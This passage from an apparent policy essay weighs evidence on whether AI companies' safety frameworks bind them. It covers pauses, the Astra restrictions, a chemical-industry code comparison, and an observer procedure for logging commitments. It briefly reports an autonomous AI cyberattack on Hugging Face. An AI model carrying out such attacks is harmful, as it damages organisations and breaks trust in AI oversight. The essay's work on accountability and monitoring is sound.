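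In the hypothetical quiet case, nobody outside the company knows about the problem, and the company halts an expensive training run anyway. The chance of a halt is again 0.8 if the framework binds, but only 0.1 if it doesn't, because the company has little other reason to stop. The ratio is 8, so the odds that the framework binds rise to 8 to 3, a probability of about 73 per cent.

On the same figures, the chance that the company carries on in the scandal case is 0.2 if the framework binds and 0.6 if it doesn't. If it does carry on, the odds that the framework binds therefore fall to a third of what they were. Ignoring both the framework and a scandal is stronger evidence that the framework doesn't bind than pausing is that it does. The observer still shouldn't lower the probability that it binds to zero, because a framework that works four times in five will sometimes fail.

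These results depend on the estimates. If the company in the quiet case had a 0.2 chance of halting without a framework, perhaps because its engineers wanted time to fix a fault, the ratio would be 4 instead of 8. An observer also shouldn't multiply the odds twice for two announcements of the same pause. Real policies can bind partially, since a framework may affect security spending without ever delaying a release.

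OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 resembles the scandal case. It followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which drew criticism from outside experts and state attorneys general. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) linked the pause to the attack. The pause is weak evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI, because a company without one might well have done the same, if only to repair its security.

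The restrictions on Astra are better evidence, partly because OpenAI tied them to the Critical threshold. The scandal also gave the company less reason to single out Astra, which had played no part in it, and outsiders didn't know how the model had scored until OpenAI told them. But the break-in had become public less than three weeks earlier, and appearing cautious was useful to OpenAI at the time. The restrictions therefore fall somewhere between the two invented cases. They are stronger evidence that the framework affected when and under what conditions OpenAI worked on Astra than that it could have stopped the model's release.

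In November, Anthropic decided to delay its next training run, although its policy did not require it to. This can't show that a duty to pause works, but it suggests that a developer will sometimes accept a delay without one, which is a reason to doubt very low estimates like the 0.1 in the quiet case.

### What a voluntary code did in the chemical industry

Other industries offer larger comparisons. After the Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's association created a code called Responsible Care and required its members to join. Members promised to keep reducing pollution, and each company's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment of its progress. Before 2002 the code, like many AI safety frameworks, required no outside certification and had no penalties for poor performance.

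Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants had 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of the average decline.

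Equivalent plants were hard to find. Dirty firms might join a code to learn from others, which would make the code look worse than it is, while firms that were already cleaning up might join for the publicity. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, illustrates one solution with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The researchers could therefore use conditions at a firm's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the firm's reasons for joining.

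This works only if the New Jersey clean-up doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up Louisiana. The size of the increase is less certain than the absence of a reduction. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and an increase in only some versions of the analysis.

The same code appears to have worked much better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the effect may be less than a quarter as large. Incentives could explain the difference between accidents and pollution, since an explosion damages the firm's own plant while much of the harm from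 pollution falls on other people. If so, AI frameworks may do more to prevent the theft of a company's models than to prevent harm to people outside the company.

From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, compared members with non-members before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have helped a little, because small effects on rare events such as accidents are hard to detect. But the result is a reason not to assume that an outside reviewer will make a weak code work.

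Nobody can repeat these studies on AI companies yet. Only about a dozen developers have published frameworks, and they include most of the leading ones, so few similar companies remain for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty with codes in other concentrated industries, where nearly every firm adopts them at about the same time. Comparing models within one company is more promising. If a company gives models just below a threshold the same safeguards as models just above it, the threshold is probably not the reason for the safeguards. This test is limited because the company also decides which side of the threshold each model falls on.

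### A procedure for observers

Observers can collect much better evidence by starting before the next dispute than by reconstructing it afterwards. The work has six steps, and observers can learn something about each from the record of autonomous weapons.

The observer begins by archiving the text with its date and a hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Zhu collected 43 framework texts in this way but could not retrieve three versions known to have existed, so the observer should save each version as it appears. The observer should also save later explanations, because the American government and OpenAI have both clarified vague rules in separate documents. The Pentagon issues dated directives years apart, but a company can replace a web page overnight, so the observer needs software that checks the page daily.

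The next step is to list each commitment separately, with its trigger, the person responsible, and any exemption or waiver. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest translating a framework into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can find to be in place or missing. "We test models thoroughly" might become "a named manager signs the test results before release". Exemptions belong on the list because they can cover most cases, as in Directive 3000.09, where they keep most known autonomous weapons from senior review. For AI, the list also has to state how much evidence triggers each duty. A weapon's category depends largely on how the military plans to use it, but a company has to discover what a model can do, and that may change when someone gives the model new tools.

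Before any trigger occurs, the observer writes down what compliance would look like and estimates how likely the company would be to act that way without the policy. Otherwise almost any conduct can seem to fit. Nobody had agreed what "halt further development" meant before Astra, so each side could choose the reading that suited it. The Pentagon's 2019 statement about senior reviews is similarly hard to interpret because nobody had settled beforehand what records each explanation would leave. Weapons programmes have defined stages, such as formal development and fielding, but AI companies may use a model internally for months before release, so the observer has to choose which dates count.

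The observer then logs each trigger, waiver and delay, including cases in which a company considered whether a trigger had occurred and decided it had not. American law offers a model. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of the yearly defence act, requires the Pentagon to list which lethal autonomous weapons senior officials have approved, which received a waiver, which are still under review and which officials did not approve. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires each waiver notice to include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

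An AI company could report similar counts each year: models assessed, thresholds met, thresholds it could not rule out, safeguards waived, and releases delayed or cancelled. It should add the number of times it decided that a rule did not apply, which the weapons law leaves out. It should also publish the counts. The Pentagon's first report to Congress was due by the end of 2025 in unclassified form, but that does not necessarily make it public.

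Counts will tell less about AI than about weapons, because a company may release only a few major models a year. Many companies also have no formal waiver, and can get the same result by interpreting a rule narrowly. The log should therefore describe each case, as in this invented entry:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Framework version 3: stop training a model that reaches the upper cyber threshold until a safeguards report is public |
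| Written in advance | Training stops within one day of the finding; chance of a stop without the policy, 0.3 |
| Events | Finding on 4 May; training stops on 9 May and resumes on 2 June; no report |
| Evidence | Company posts and a data-centre contractor's records |
| Result | Stopped four days late; resumed without the report; commitment broken |

The fifth step is to seek evidence that the company did not write, such as the contractor's records. An observer can look for court filings, tests by customers, statements from former staff, and the logs of any organisation that a model has attacked. Judging by the weapons cases, records made for another purpose may also help. The UN panel's embargo finding on the Kargu-2 drone, for example, did not depend on the drone's software logs. The comparison with weapons fails because AI companies have no equivalent of the Government Accountability Office,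 which can question Pentagon staff for Congress. A hired reviewer can partly fill that role. According to Homewood and colleagues, some employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management, though others may censor themselves.

Finally, the observer rescores the company after each revision and keeps the old score. Each decision should get one mark under the version in force at the time and another under the previous version. A single mark would hide a change in the rule, such as the Pentagon's 2023 exemption of guns on uncrewed ships from senior review. Companies revise their policies much more often than the Pentagon does, and Zhu counted nine versions of Anthropic's. An observer with limited time could rescore only the commitments that changed, provided they identify the changes by comparing the two texts and not from the company's summary.

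### Gaming, candour and secrecy

Companies will try to improve whatever observers measure. If observers reward delays, a company can announce an early release date it never expected to meet, then claim it delayed the model for safety. This is harder to do if the log includes internal schedules, or at least earlier statements to customers. Responsible Care shows the value of measuring results as well as procedures. Chief executives signed their yearly assessments, but the researchers judged the code by plants' reports of toxic releases, which the law required from both members and non-members.

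Observers can also keep their predictions private and publish only the hash of the file. When they later release the predictions, anyone can confirm that the observers didn't alter them, and the company will have had no chance to tailor its behaviour to the test. However, the company can't object to an unfair standard in advance, so it should at least get to reply before the scores come out. Some gaming is harmless. For example, if a company pays for a competent outside test only to raise its score, the test still gets done.

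A more serious worry is that scoring penalises companies for candour, as it did when OpenAI answered a survey question about internal use that its rivals left unanswered. Observers can reduce this problem by scoring disclosure separately from conduct and by reporting a range where evidence is missing. They can also treat silence as evidence. For example, if a company publishes good safety results with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.4, it stays silent with probability 0.2 after good results and 0.6 after bad ones. An observer who sees no results should therefore divide the odds that they were good by three.

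That calculation works only if the company is free to publish. An army that classifies every test result is equally silent about good and bad ones, so the ratio is 1 and its silence is not evidence either way. AI companies fall somewhere between these cases, and their silence about a routine safety test is more suspicious than silence about how they protect a model from theft.

Some secrecy is justified. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. A reviewer with access to an AI company's systems could do similar damage.

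Companies can limit the security risk of a review without refusing it by making reviewers read sensitive files in a supervised room, logging every file they open, and dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. Homewood and colleagues suggest publishing the overall result and giving a fuller summary only to those who need it, much as the Pentagon may put details in a classified annex for Congress. The public still has to trust whoever reads the fuller version. But a company rarely needs to hide how many times it waived a rule, and if it refuses to publish that number, it should have to explain what an attacker could learn from it.
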